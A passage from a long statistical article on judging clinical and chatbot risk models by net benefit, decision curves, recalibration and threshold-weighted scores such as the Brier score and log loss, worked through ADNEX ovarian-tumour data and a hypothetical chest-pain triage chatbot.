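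The net benefit of treat all simplifies to (prevalence − t)/(1 − t), which is 0 when the threshold t equals the prevalence, so the curves for treat all and treat none cross there. Treat all has the higher net benefit of the two at thresholds below the prevalence, and treat none has the higher net benefit above it. Among the 894 women, the curves cross at 48.5%, so ADNEX should be compared with treat all throughout the clinicians' range. Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX had a higher net benefit than treat all at every threshold in that range.

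In *Clinical utility of risk models to refer patients with adnexal masses*, two older scores for assessing these tumours, the Risk of Malignancy Index and ROMA, had a lower net benefit than referring every patient at thresholds up to 10% or 15%. At a threshold of 20%, the Risk of Malignancy Index had a net benefit of 0.270, compared with 0.348 for ADNEX.

Hoessly (2026) explains such results in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*. A model beats treat none exactly when the outcome rate among the people it flags is above t, and it beats treat all exactly when the rate among the people it clears is below t. Of the 578 women whose risk ADNEX put at 10% or more, 72% had cancer, as did 6.3% of the 316 it put below 10%. Both conditions therefore hold at a threshold of 10%, the second by a smaller margin. If 11% of the women below the cut-off had had cancer, treat all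 would have been better, because someone with a threshold of 10% should have wanted advanced surgery for them too.

If a model falls below both treat all and treat none at a threshold t, the people it flags have the outcome less often than t and the people it clears have it more often than t, so it has the two groups the wrong way round. Suppose a chatbot sends 40 of 100 callers to hospital, 2 of whom need treatment, and tells 60 to wait, 12 of whom need it. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit per 100 callers is 2 − 38/9 = −2.2, compared with 4.4 for treat all and 0 for treat none. Doing the opposite would score 12 − 48/9 = 6.7. Advice this bad is presumably rare. More often, a model beats one of the two policies and loses to the other.

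### A review of 32 measures

Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 measures of a model's performance by two criteria. The first is whether a measure is proper, meaning that its expected value is best when the model gives the correct probabilities. The second is whether it has a clear focus, meaning that it either describes statistical performance alone or properly accounts for the harms of errors.

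| Type of measure | Number | Meet both criteria | Fail at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3 | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve, partial AUROC |
| Calibration | 6 | All | None |
| Overall fit | 9 | 7, including the Brier score and log loss | Discrimination slope, mean absolute error |
| Classification | 11 | None | All, including accuracy, sensitivity and specificity |
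| Clinical utility | 3 | Net benefit, standardised net benefit, expected cost | None |

Seventeen measures meet both criteria and fourteen meet one. Only F1, a popular alternative to accuracy that combines precision with recall, meets neither. The researchers recommend that every study report the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve or a similar measure, and a plot of the stated probabilities for people with and without the outcome. They accept sensitivity and specificity as descriptive measures if a study reports both.

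Accuracy is improper at a threshold of 10% because it can rank a wrong model above a correct one. In a group of women with a true risk of 30%, a model that correctly predicts 30% recommends advanced surgery for all of them. Since 70% of them don't need it, the model's accuracy in this group is 30%. A model that wrongly predicts 5% recommends the conservative operation and is 70% accurate. The correct model has the higher net benefit in this group, 0.3 − 0.7/9 = 0.22, compared with 0 for the wrong model.

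Something similar happened with real data. ADNEX had underestimated risk among the 894 women, who had 23% more cancers than it predicted, so the researchers recalibrated its probabilities. This raised the probabilities and put more women above the 10% cut-off.

| At a threshold of 10% | Original ADNEX | Recalibrated ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 414 | 427 |
| Needless advanced operations | 164 | 269 |
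| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |

Recalibration led to 13 more cancers being found and 105 more needless operations, or about 8 per additional cancer. Someone with a threshold of 10% would accept up to 9, so net benefit rises very slightly. Accuracy falls by ten percentage points because it counts each needless operation as heavily as a missed cancer. F1 falls for a similar reason. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of missed cases, so it also weights both errors equally, and it ignores true negatives. A developer who chose between these versions by accuracy or F1 would pick the one with the worse probabilities.

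Net benefit can't distinguish them very well either, since it depends only on which side of the threshold each woman's predicted probability falls. Wrong probabilities can't have a higher net benefit on average than the correct ones, but they can have the same net benefit. This is one reason the review also recommends a calibration plot.

The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025 with the same count and recommendations. The researchers are not neutral about the outcome, since one of them, Vickers, co-invented decision curves, but anyone can check the arithmetic from the 894 published predictions.

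There seems to be no formal reply to the review, though other researchers still recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient, which the review advises against. This coefficient is the correlation between a model's recommendations and the outcomes. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) notes that it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, and that Chicco and Jurman preferred it to accuracy and F1. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) looks at 29 papers on using language models to select studies for systematic reviews. Only 3 of them used the coefficient, and *LLM4SCREENLIT* calls this a missed opportunity because so few of the articles screened are relevant.

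The coefficient exposes a model that gets high accuracy by always predicting the common outcome. But it has no term for how much worse one error is than the other, and it fell from 0.63 to 0.48 when ADNEX was recalibrated. *LLM4SCREENLIT* also criticises the same papers for paying too little attention to costs and benefits, and using the coefficient would not fix that.

### Matching the population served

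Net benefit depends on prevalence, so a result from one population may not apply to another. The formula makes this clearer when written with sensitivity and specificity:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × t/(1 − t).

At the 10% cut-off, ADNEX had a sensitivity of 95.4% and a specificity of 64.3%. Keeping these fixed and changing only the prevalence gives the following net benefits per 1,000 women at a 10% threshold.

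| Prevalence | ADNEX | Treat all | Treat none | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.5% | 443 | 428 | 0 | ADNEX |
| 20% | 159 | 111 | 0 | ADNEX |
| 5% | 10 | −56 | 0 | ADNEX |
| 2% | −20 | −89 | 0 | Treat none |

ADNEX is the best of the three at any prevalence between about 4% and 61%. Above 61%, so many women have cancer that the few it misses outweigh the operations it avoids. Below 4%, most of the women it flags have benign tumours.

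An evaluator can get the same results by reweighting the test set. Each case with the outcome gets a weight equal to the outcome's prevalence in the population served divided by its prevalence in the test set. Each case without the outcome gets a weight equal to the proportion of people without the outcome in that population divided by the proportion in the test set. For a population with a prevalence of 5%, each woman with cancer counts as 0.05/0.485 = 0.10 of a case and each woman with a benign tumour as 0.95/0.515 = 1.85 cases. The 414 true positives count as 43 and the 164 false positives as 303. Net benefit is (43 − 303/9)/894, or about 0.01, as in the table.

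If a chatbot is tested on equal numbers of emergencies and minor complaints, but perhaps one in twenty of its users has an emergency, the results without reweighting would make needless trips look much rarer than they would be in practice.

Reweighting by outcome assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations, which is often untrue. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* warns that studies which recruit sick and healthy people separately may overestimate both, because the groups can be easier to tell apart than patients seen in practice. If the populations also differ in age or severity, the evaluator can weight cases by those characteristics too, provided the test set includes enough people of each kind. Reweighting also doesn't change the model's probabilities. If the developers adjusted them for a lower prevalence, fewer women would be above the cut-off,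 and sensitivity and specificity would both change.

### Sampling error

Among 894 women, the net benefit of using ADNEX was 0.0144 higher than that of treating everyone, but another sample of 894 women would give a slightly different figure. Researchers disagree about what to do with this uncertainty.

Vickers and three colleagues argue against significance tests for net benefit in their 2023 article *Decision curve analysis*. They imagine a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. One has arrived in time on 70% of past trips and the other on 67%. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the statistician has to take one of them and should take the first. A doctor seeing a patient also has to choose, because the patient will either have a biopsy or not, whatever the p value.

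They also show that if doctors waited for statistical significance before using a model, they would go on doing needless biopsies in the meantime. In a hypothetical study of 600 men, a prostate cancer model has a net benefit of 0.1674 at a threshold of 10%, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to avoiding 9 needless biopsies per 100 men, but it narrowly misses significance. A study with reasonable power would need to be four or five times as large. At a threshold of 7.5% it would need about 12,000 men, and at 5% even 250,000 would not be enough.

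Other researchers want studies to report confidence intervals. The 2023 article quotes an editorial by Kerr, Marsh and Janes, who say that policy makers "need some quantification of uncertainty" and that intervals matter most where the current policy is to treat nobody. Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody has explained how an interval should change a particular decision. They agree that uncertainty can justify more research. If the interval includes substantial harm, they would still use the model for now but want it tested on more patients.

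Their argument is convincing when two options are equally easy to take up, as with the two buses, but weaker when one is already in place. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* points out that replacing established care too early can cause irrecoverable losses, so a risk-averse health service might reasonably wait. The same could be true of a chatbot that a health service plans to offer to millions of people at once. Waiting can also do harm, and an evaluator who reports the size of the uncertainty lets the service weigh that harm against the risk of switching too early.

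If researchers do report an interval, it should be for the difference between two policies. A sample that happens to include more cancers raises the net benefit of both, so much of the uncertainty cancels out in the difference. The 95% interval for ADNEX's own net benefit is 0.411 to 0.475, which includes the 0.428 of treat all, but an approximate 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the four counts, is 0.004 to 0.025, which excludes zero.

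Bayesian methods estimate how likely each policy is to be the best, which is more useful to know. For a yes-or-no outcome, the method in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* starts with probability distributions for the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, given the data. A computer draws thousands of sets of values from these distributions and calculates the net benefit of every policy for each set. The share of draws in which a policy has the highest net benefit is the probability that it is the best.

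In one example, data on 2,403 women are used to compare ADNEX with treat all, treat none and a hypothetical standard test with 81% sensitivity and 88% specificity.

| Threshold | Most likely best policy | Probability that it is best |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | ADNEX | over 99.9% |
| 41% | ADNEX | 74% |
| 50% | Standard test | 84% |

At a threshold of 41%, there is a 26% chance that the standard test is better, but the expected difference is only 0.003, so choosing wrongly would probably do little harm. The researchers measure the expected loss with the expected value of perfect information, the average net benefit lost from not knowing for certain which policy is best. It is at most about 0.003 at the thresholds they consider, or 3 net true positives per 1,000 decisions. A health service can compare that loss with the cost of another study.

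All these figures treat the model as fixed. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026) argue in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* that this leaves out part of the uncertainty, because developers with data on other patients would have built a different model. They split the variance of each performance measure between the model and the test sample. In their case study, the model accounted for 12% of the variance in the Brier score and 78% in the calibration slope, a measure of whether probabilities are too extreme. A larger test sample would therefore reduce uncertainty about the Brier score much more than about the calibration slope. Someone deciding whether to use a finished system mainly needs the interval that treats the model as fixed, since that system will give the advice. The wider interval, which includes variance due to the model, is more relevant to a developer choosing between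 collecting more training data and running a larger test.

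## Checking whether the model's probabilities can guide action

Net benefit uses the threshold t both to weight false positives and to turn the model's stated probabilities into actions. The weight depends only on people's values, but the actions match those values only if the outcome occurs in about 10% of the cases where the model says 10%. Otherwise people act at a different real risk from the one they chose.

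Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated, no other cut-off has a higher expected net benefit than t, the threshold set by the person's values. If the model is miscalibrated, another cut-off may be better, even though those values haven't changed.

### A model that ranks well but understates risk

Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain ask a chatbot for advice, and 200 of them need treatment tonight. The model divides them into three groups, but its risk estimate for each group is only a quarter of the real risk.

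| Group | Callers | Need treatment | Real risk | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 70 | 70% | 17.5% |
| Middle | 400 | 120 | 30% | 7.5% |
| Low | 500 | 10 | 2% | 0.5% |

The AUROC is 0.83, so the model ranks callers well. But at a threshold of 10%, it sends only the high group to hospital, including 30 people who don't need treatment, and 130 people who do need it stay at home. Its net benefit per 1,000 callers is 70 − 30/9 = 66.7, compared with 200 − 800/9 = 111.1 for sending everyone. With correct probabilities, the middle group would go too, and net benefit would be 190 − 310/9 = 155.6.

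### How a decision curve reveals miscalibration

As the previous section explained, a model does worse than treat all when the people it clears have the outcome more often than t. Here 130 of the 900 cleared callers, or 14.4%, need treatment. The model gave all 900 a risk below 10%, so unless this is chance, its probabilities are too low for that group. A net benefit below zero shows instead that the probabilities are too high for the people the model flags.

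*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, the journal version of Hoessly's article, expresses net benefit in terms of the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. If s is the share of all cases that the model flags,

net benefit = s/(1 − t) × (PPV − t).

An evaluator who knows s can therefore work out the PPV from the decision curve. In the example, s is 0.1 and the PPV is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0667/0.1 = 70%. The average stated risk in this group was 17.5%, so the probabilities are much too low here as well.

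Hoessly's examples include a model for seriously ill hospital patients that uses only age and blood pressure. It does worse than treat all at thresholds between about 10% and 23%, because patients with predictions below the threshold have the outcome at a rate above the threshold. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a model that overestimated risk instead. Its developers built it on one US health survey and tested it on another. Among the tenth of people with the highest predictions, all above 50%, only 40% to 45% had diabetes. The model was useful at thresholds from 10% to about 18%, but its net benefit was negative above that. At 18%, a negative net benefit means more than 4.5 false alarms for every true case flagged.

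Hoessly also splits net benefit into two terms. One depends on how far the flagged group's average stated risk exceeds t, and the other on how far that group's observed rate exceeds its stated risk. For the chatbot, these terms are 8.3 and 58.3 per 1,000 callers. Miscalibration reduces net benefit by 88.9 overall, even though the second term makes it look beneficial, because the harm falls on the middle group, which the model does not flag. An evaluator should therefore check calibration on both sides of the threshold.

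A model can also be badly calibrated and still beat both treat all and treat none. At a threshold of 15%, the chatbot's net benefit is 64.7, compared with 58.8 for treat all. Correct probabilities would raise the chatbot's net benefit to 135.3.

### The upper envelope decision curve

In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard and colleagues propose an upper envelope decision curve to show this kind of loss. The curve plots the highest net benefit at each threshold t, found by trying every possible cut-off on the model's stated probabilities while keeping the weight on false positives at t/(1 − t).

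Recalibration changes the probabilities but keeps cases in the same order, so it can only change how far down the ranking people act. The envelope shows the best net benefit from any cut-off, so the gap between it and the model's own curve is the most that recalibration could gain at each threshold.

| Threshold | Model's own curve | Treat all | Upper envelope | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
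| 5% | 173.7 | 157.9 | 173.7 | 0 |
| 10% | 66.7 | 111.1 | 155.6 | 88.9 |
| 15% | 64.7 | 58.8 | 135.3 | 70.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| 40% | 0 | −333.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

These figures are net true positives per 1,000 callers in the chatbot example. The stated risks are equally wrong at thresholds of 5% and 10%, but at 5% they put every group on the right side of the threshold, so recalibration would gain nothing. In a simulation by Millard and colleagues with 10,000 cases, recalibration could have improved net benefit substantially at thresholds between 10% and 60%.

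The envelope somewhat overstates the achievable net benefit, because the same cases serve both to choose the best cut-off and to measure its net benefit. In a small sample, even a perfectly calibrated model will usually show a gap between its curve and the envelope. Millard and colleagues suggest confidence intervals for both. For a single threshold, *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler rule, which is to look for further gains only if the model's net benefit is more than one standard error below the maximum.

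### Recalibrating or moving the cut-off

An evaluator who has cases with known outcomes can either correct the model's probabilities or keep them and choose a better cut-off. The usual correction is logistic recalibration, which replaces the log-odds of each stated probability with a + b × log-odds and estimates a and b from those cases. A more flexible method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that can have any shape as long as it never falls.

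The evaluator can instead choose a cut-off by fixing t according to the user's values and finding the cut-off with the highest net benefit. In the example, someone with a threshold of 10% should go to hospital at any stated risk above 0.5%. Because t is fixed, the weight on a needless trip stays at one ninth for every cut-off. Choosing t to maximise net benefit would be a mistake because it would change that weight.

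Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that the two repairs lead to the same decisions if the real risk never falls as the stated risk rises. They consider the repairs equally demanding, since both require an estimate of how stated risks relate to real ones. But recalibration is the better choice when users have different or unknown values, because the same recalibrated probabilities serve someone with a threshold of 10% and someone with a threshold of 30%, while a cut-off has to be chosen separately for each threshold.

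Neither repair can distinguish between people to whom the model gives the same probability. If the model gives a risk of 20% both to people whose actual risk is 5% and to people whose actual risk is 35%, the average may be right, but someone in the first group with a threshold of 10% would still get the wrong advice. Reducing this error requires more information about each case, for example through further training.

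Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested these ideas on 6 language models and 14 hate-speech datasets. Common measures of calibration error predicted very poorly how much recalibration would improve decisions. A direct estimate of the regret from miscalibration at the chosen threshold did much better (r² = 0.88). Similarly, recalibrating ADNEX improved its probabilities but barely changed net benefit at the 10% threshold.

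### How much data each repair needs

A few hundred labelled cases may be enough to correct a model that consistently overestimates or underestimates risk. In one simulation by Mishra and colleagues, a model overestimated every risk and achieved 28% of the maximum possible net benefit at a threshold of 30%. Logistic recalibration on 500 cases raised this to 42%, and using 10,000 cases instead gave almost no further improvement.

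In another simulation, the model underestimated risks near the threshold and overestimated them elsewhere. Logistic recalibration raised the model's score only from 43% to 46%, even with 10,000 cases, because it adjusts just two parameters and can't correct an error of that shape. A version that also required a high net benefit at the threshold reached 50%, but only 46% when fitted to 500 cases.

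The number of people with the outcome matters as much as the total number of people. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, applied a score developed on 2015 data to four later US school surveys. The score's AUROC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys. The researchers repeatedly drew samples of new labelled cases and adjusted only the intercept, a.

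| New labelled cases | Typical number with a suicide attempt | Share of repetitions with close calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 to 114 | 76% to 88% |
| 2,000 | 157 to 225 | 92% to 100% |

Re-estimating the whole model needed more data, and with 250 new cases it lowered the AUROC by about 0.04. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* likewise found that refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data. In the one survey where the old score was already well calibrated, updating mostly added random error.

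Choosing a cut-off directly is also unreliable in small samples. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, drew thousands of simulated studies from data on 44,503 people. Choosing the best cut-off within each simulated study overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and 1.8 points with 1,000. They chose cut-offs that maximised the Youden index instead of net benefit, but using the same people to choose and test a cut-off causes the same problem with either measure. The evaluator should set some labelled cases aside to test the repair.

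### When the population changes

Both repairs assume that a stated risk will correspond to the same real risk as it did among the labelled cases. Suppose the developers recalibrate the chatbot so that it correctly gives the middle group a risk of 30%, then offer it to a population in which only 5% of callers need treatment. If sick and healthy callers each have the same symptoms as before, the middle group's real risk falls to 8.3%. At a threshold of 10%, the recalibrated model and the cut-off chosen from the old cases both still send this group to hospital. Net benefit is 6.6 per 1,000 callers with either repair and 13.5 with the original model, whose stated risk of 7.5% for this group happens to be nearly right in the new population.

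The failure is easier to notice and correct with recalibrated probabilities than with a bare cut-off, which gives no predicted risk to compare with outcomes. With probabilities, an evaluator can compare the average predicted risk with the share of new callers who need treatment, and shift the intercept if they differ. This may not be enough if the sick callers now have different symptoms, and the evaluator will need new labelled cases to find out.

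A model's probabilities can also be too high or too low for a subgroup. Mishra and colleagues examined a heart-risk score in 538 Black men. The score predicted an average ten-year risk of 12.5%, but only 7.1% of the men had a cardiovascular event. Standard recalibration barely changed net benefit at the 7.5% threshold for statins. Recalibration that gave more weight to cases near the threshold raised net benefit from 18% to 30% of the maximum, but the 95% interval ran from 1% to 58%, so the improvement is uncertain.

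Without labelled cases, one can still choose a more cautious cut-off. Rothblum and Yona calculate the cut-off with the smallest worst-case regret when stated risks may be wrong by up to a given amount. If they may be wrong by up to 8 percentage points, the method lowers the cut-off for someone with a 5% threshold to 2%, because missing a case would be 19 times as bad as acting needlessly. It leaves a 10% threshold unchanged. On data from patients with brain injuries, a version of this method removed the harm that a model caused in a subgroup where it was poorly calibrated. But assuming too large an error reduced net benefit when the model had enough training data.

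### Getting probabilities from a language model

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one, such as the chance, from 0 to 100%, that a person needs hospital treatment tonight. Another way is to use the probabilities that the model calculates for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. If the evaluator asks a yes-or-no question about the outcome, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" can serve as the estimated risk.

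A third way is to ask the model about its answer in a separate query. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares three versions of this: reading the probability of the token "true" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct, asking for a percentage, and asking for a rating from "very low" to "very high". Evaluators can also ask the original question many times and count how often the model gives each answer.

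A model's confidence in its answer can differ from the risk a user needs to know. A model could be 95% confident that "go to hospital" is good advice for someone with a 15% risk of a bad outcome. The evaluator should therefore ask the model for the probability of the outcome. Most of the recent evidence concerns confidence in answers, so it can only suggest what to expect from stated risks.

The evidence gives little reason to trust a model's stated confidence without checking it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100%, in multiples of 5. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. Larger models may do better, since their stated confidence varied less with the wording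 of the request in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026).

Round numbers also limit the choice of cut-off. If a model gives only 5%, 10% or 20%, a cut-off can divide the callers only between 5% and 10% or between 10% and 20%, even if users have many different thresholds. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes calculating a continuous estimate from the token probabilities of the digits in the stated number. In one comparison, users could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting the least confident 28.1% of answers with this estimate, compared with 39.7% with the stated numbers alone.

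Researchers disagree about which method is best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists different studies favouring stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated sampling, and shows that the result can depend on how calibration is measured, even for identical answers. Token probabilities are harder to obtain, since some companies reveal only the 20 most likely tokens. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that users see only the text, so good token probabilities don't show that the number in a chatbot's reply is reliable. If users will act on that number, it is the one to test, with the same prompt they will use.

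Training can improve calibration, but the improvement may not carry over fully to new kinds of questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measures a training method's effect on expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and observed accuracy. When confidence scores combined repeated answers, the error fell from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on questions like those in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. Even after training, the error on unfamiliar questions was slightly larger than the untrained model's error on familiar ones.

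*Cite What You Explore* (2026) is closer to the chest-pain case because its models predict diseases. Recalibration on separate cases reduced the Brier score and calibration error of all three models. At every threshold tested, the recalibrated models had a higher net benefit than reviewing every patient. However, the researchers set those thresholds around the diseases' prevalence, so the results don't show whether the models would help at the thresholds that patients or doctors would choose.

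## Averaging over thresholds to get one score

If one model is best at every plausible threshold, an evaluator doesn't need a single score. The choice is harder when two decision curves cross. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compares two yes-or-no tests for a disease that affects 20% of patients. The sensitive test detects 95% of cases and correctly clears 50% of people without the disease. The specific test detects 50% and clears 95%.

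| Threshold | Net benefit, sensitive test | Net benefit, specific test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.169 | 0.098 |
| 10% | 0.146 | 0.096 |
| 20% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 30% | 0.019 | 0.083 |
| 40% | −0.077 | 0.073 |

If every user has a threshold below 20%, the sensitive test is better for all of them. If users' thresholds run from 10% to 40%, each test is better for some users, and an evaluator who has to pick one test must decide how much weight to give each threshold. This problem is common. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) cites a comparison of classifiers in which only one of ten datasets had a classifier that was best at every cut-off.

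A single score combines results across thresholds by giving each threshold a weight. The Brier score, log loss and AUROC all do this, although researchers who report them rarely realize they are choosing weights.

### Regret and net benefit

In symbols, the regret defined in the first section is

R(t) = t × FP + (1 − t) × FN,

where FP and FN are false positives and missed cases as shares of all people. True positives equal the prevalence minus the missed cases, so

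NB(t) = prevalence − FN − FP × t/(1 − t)

= prevalence − [(1 − t) × FN + t × FP]/(1 − t)

= prevalence − R(t)/(1 − t).

Of all patients, the sensitive test gives 40% a false alarm and misses a case in 1%. At a threshold of 10%, its regret is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.049, and its net benefit is 0.20 − 0.049/0.9 = 0.146, as in the table.

At any one threshold, the model with the lower regret also has the higher net benefit. Averages over several thresholds can rank the models differently, because net benefit involves dividing by 1 − t, which gives high thresholds more weight. Over thresholds from 5% to 34%, the sensitive test has the lower average regret (0.086 against 0.088), but the specific test has the higher average net benefit (0.090 against 0.088). *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* attributes this disagreement to different assumptions about harm. Averaging net benefit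 assumes that a missed case is equally harmful at every threshold, while averaging regret assumes that the harms of a missed case and a false alarm always add up to the same total. Which assumption is reasonable depends on how much people with different thresholds stand to gain or lose.

### The Brier score as an average of regret

Suppose a model gives one case a probability s, and people with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100% all use it to decide whether to act. If the outcome is absent, everyone with a threshold below s acts needlessly, at a cost of t each. Their average cost is

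∫₀ˢ t dt = s²/2.

If the outcome is present, everyone with a threshold above s misses it, at a cost of 1 − t each. The average cost is then

∫ₛ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − s)²/2.

Both results are half the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so averaging over all cases gives half the Brier score.

If the error costs are 2t and 2(1 − t), which sum to 2, the average equals the Brier score. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, use costs of t and 1 − t, so their average is half the Brier score. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* uses costs that sum to 2, so that each error costs 1 at a threshold of 50%. Flores and colleagues define costs that sum to 1 but omit the factor of two from their theorem, although it appears in their proof. The factor doesn't affect which model scores best, but anyone comparing figures from different articles needs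 to know which costs each one uses.

Because a yes-or-no test makes the same errors at every threshold, its regret is a straight line in t. Its average regret over all thresholds is therefore its regret at 50%, which is 0.205 for the sensitive test and 0.07 for the specific one. Doubling these gives Brier scores of 0.41 and 0.14, which are also the two tests' error rates. For a chatbot whose only answers are "go" and "wait", the Brier score is therefore 1 minus accuracy and has the same fault as accuracy.

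### Log loss

Other scores use other weights. Zhu and colleagues cite a 1989 result by Schervish that covers every proper scoring rule with no penalty for a perfect prediction. Each of these rules adds up regret over thresholds with its own set of weights. For log loss the weight is 1/(t(1 − t)). If the outcome is absent, the total for one case is

∫₀ˢ t/(t(1 − t)) dt = −ln(1 − s),

and if it is present, the total is

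∫ₛ¹ (1 − t)/(t(1 − t)) dt = −ln(s).

Log loss gives a threshold of 50% a weight of 4, a threshold of 10% about 11, and a threshold of 1% about 101. This spreads the weight evenly over the log-odds of the threshold, so thresholds from 1% to 10% together count as much as those from 10% to 55%. In the Brier score, thresholds from 10% to 55% count five times as much as those from 1% to 10%.

Log loss isn't strictly an average, because its weights have no finite total. A model gets an infinite penalty if it gives a probability of 0 to a case that has the outcome. Flores and colleagues recommend log loss where one error is often far worse than the other, and the Brier score where the tradeoffs are more moderate.

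### The objection to the Brier score

Assel and colleagues consider an example in which the disease is cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes adds relatively little harm to an operation, while missing the spread leads to a recurrence. Surgeons should therefore use a low threshold and prefer the sensitive test, but the specific test has a much better Brier score. The specific test still scores better (0.117 against 0.139) if each test result is converted into the actual probability of disease among people with that result.

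The same thing happens with models that give probabilities. In the article, a model that overstates every risk has a worse Brier score than one that understates every risk (0.171 against 0.154), but a higher net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.158 against 0.148). Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, repeats a simpler example. For a person whose real risk is 10%, a prediction of 0% has a better expected Brier score than a prediction of 25% (0.10 against 0.1125). Yet someone with a 5% threshold should act, and would do so only if given the 25% prediction.

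Assel and colleagues attribute the problem to the Brier score's dependence on prevalence. Flores and colleagues restate the objection in terms of thresholds, which makes the problem clearer. Only 15% of the Brier score's weight falls on thresholds between 5% and 20%. Half falls on thresholds above 50%, which would suit only a surgeon who considered an unnecessary lymph node removal worse than a missed cancer.

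This objection is to the weights, and Assel and colleagues don't claim it applies to every average. They say a version of the Brier score that penalizes the two errors differently might work well, although they knew of nobody who used one in practice. They have used the ordinary Brier score in the early stages of developing models.

### The bounded Brier score

Flores and colleagues reply by averaging regret only over plausible thresholds, from a to b. The evaluator first raises every stated probability below a to a, and lowers every one above b to b. The score for one case is then

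[(y − s\*)² − (y − y\*)²]/(b − a),

where y is the outcome, s\* is the adjusted probability, and y\* is the outcome adjusted in the same way, so that 0 becomes a and 1 becomes b. The second square removes the penalty that the adjustment would otherwise impose on a perfect prediction. The mean over all cases is the bounded Brier score, which equals twice the average regret between a and b. With a = 0 and b = 1, it is the ordinary Brier score.

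Suppose a model gives two callers with chest pain a 10% risk, and plausible thresholds run from 0.05 to 0.20.

| | Caller who does not need treatment | Caller who needs treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted probability | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Adjusted outcome | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Calculation | (0.10² − 0.05²)/0.15 | (0.90² − 0.80²)/0.15 |
| Bounded Brier score | 0.05 | 1.13 |
| Average regret | 0.025 | 0.567 |

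One can check the last row directly. The first caller makes a needless trip if their threshold is between 5% and 10%. This is a third of the range, and the average loss there is 0.075, which gives 1/3 × 0.075 = 0.025. The second caller stays at home if their threshold is between 10% and 20%. This is two thirds of the range, and the average loss there is 0.85, which gives 2/3 × 0.85 = 0.567.

The bounded score would be the same for a stated risk of 1% as for one of 4%, because nobody with a threshold in the range would act on either. It is therefore proper but not strictly proper, since other probabilities may tie with the true one for the best expected score. A developer who used only this score would have no reason to get those low risks right, although a caller with a threshold of 3% would need them to be accurate.

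The next table applies the bounded score to the example from Assel and colleagues, with thresholds from 5% to 20%.

| Policy | Brier score | Bounded Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.118 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.185 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Treat all | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |
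| Treat none | 0.20 | 0.350 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sensitive test now comes first and treat none comes last, as they should. To make the scores easier to read, Flores and colleagues suggest rescaling them so that a perfect model gets 100% and a model that assigns everyone a risk equal to the prevalence gets 0%. On that scale, the sensitive test scores 41% and the specific test 7.5%.

Flores and colleagues simulated a million patients and got the same bounded scores for these four policies, apart from rounding. Their results for the models that give probabilities are less reliable. The model they label "well calibrated" has a worse Brier score (0.17) than the version that understates risk (0.15). That should be impossible in so large a sample, so they seem not to have reproduced the original models. The figures from Assel and colleagues support the reply anyway. At thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%,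 the model that overstates risk has a higher net benefit than the one that understates it, so it would almost certainly do better on an average over this range too.

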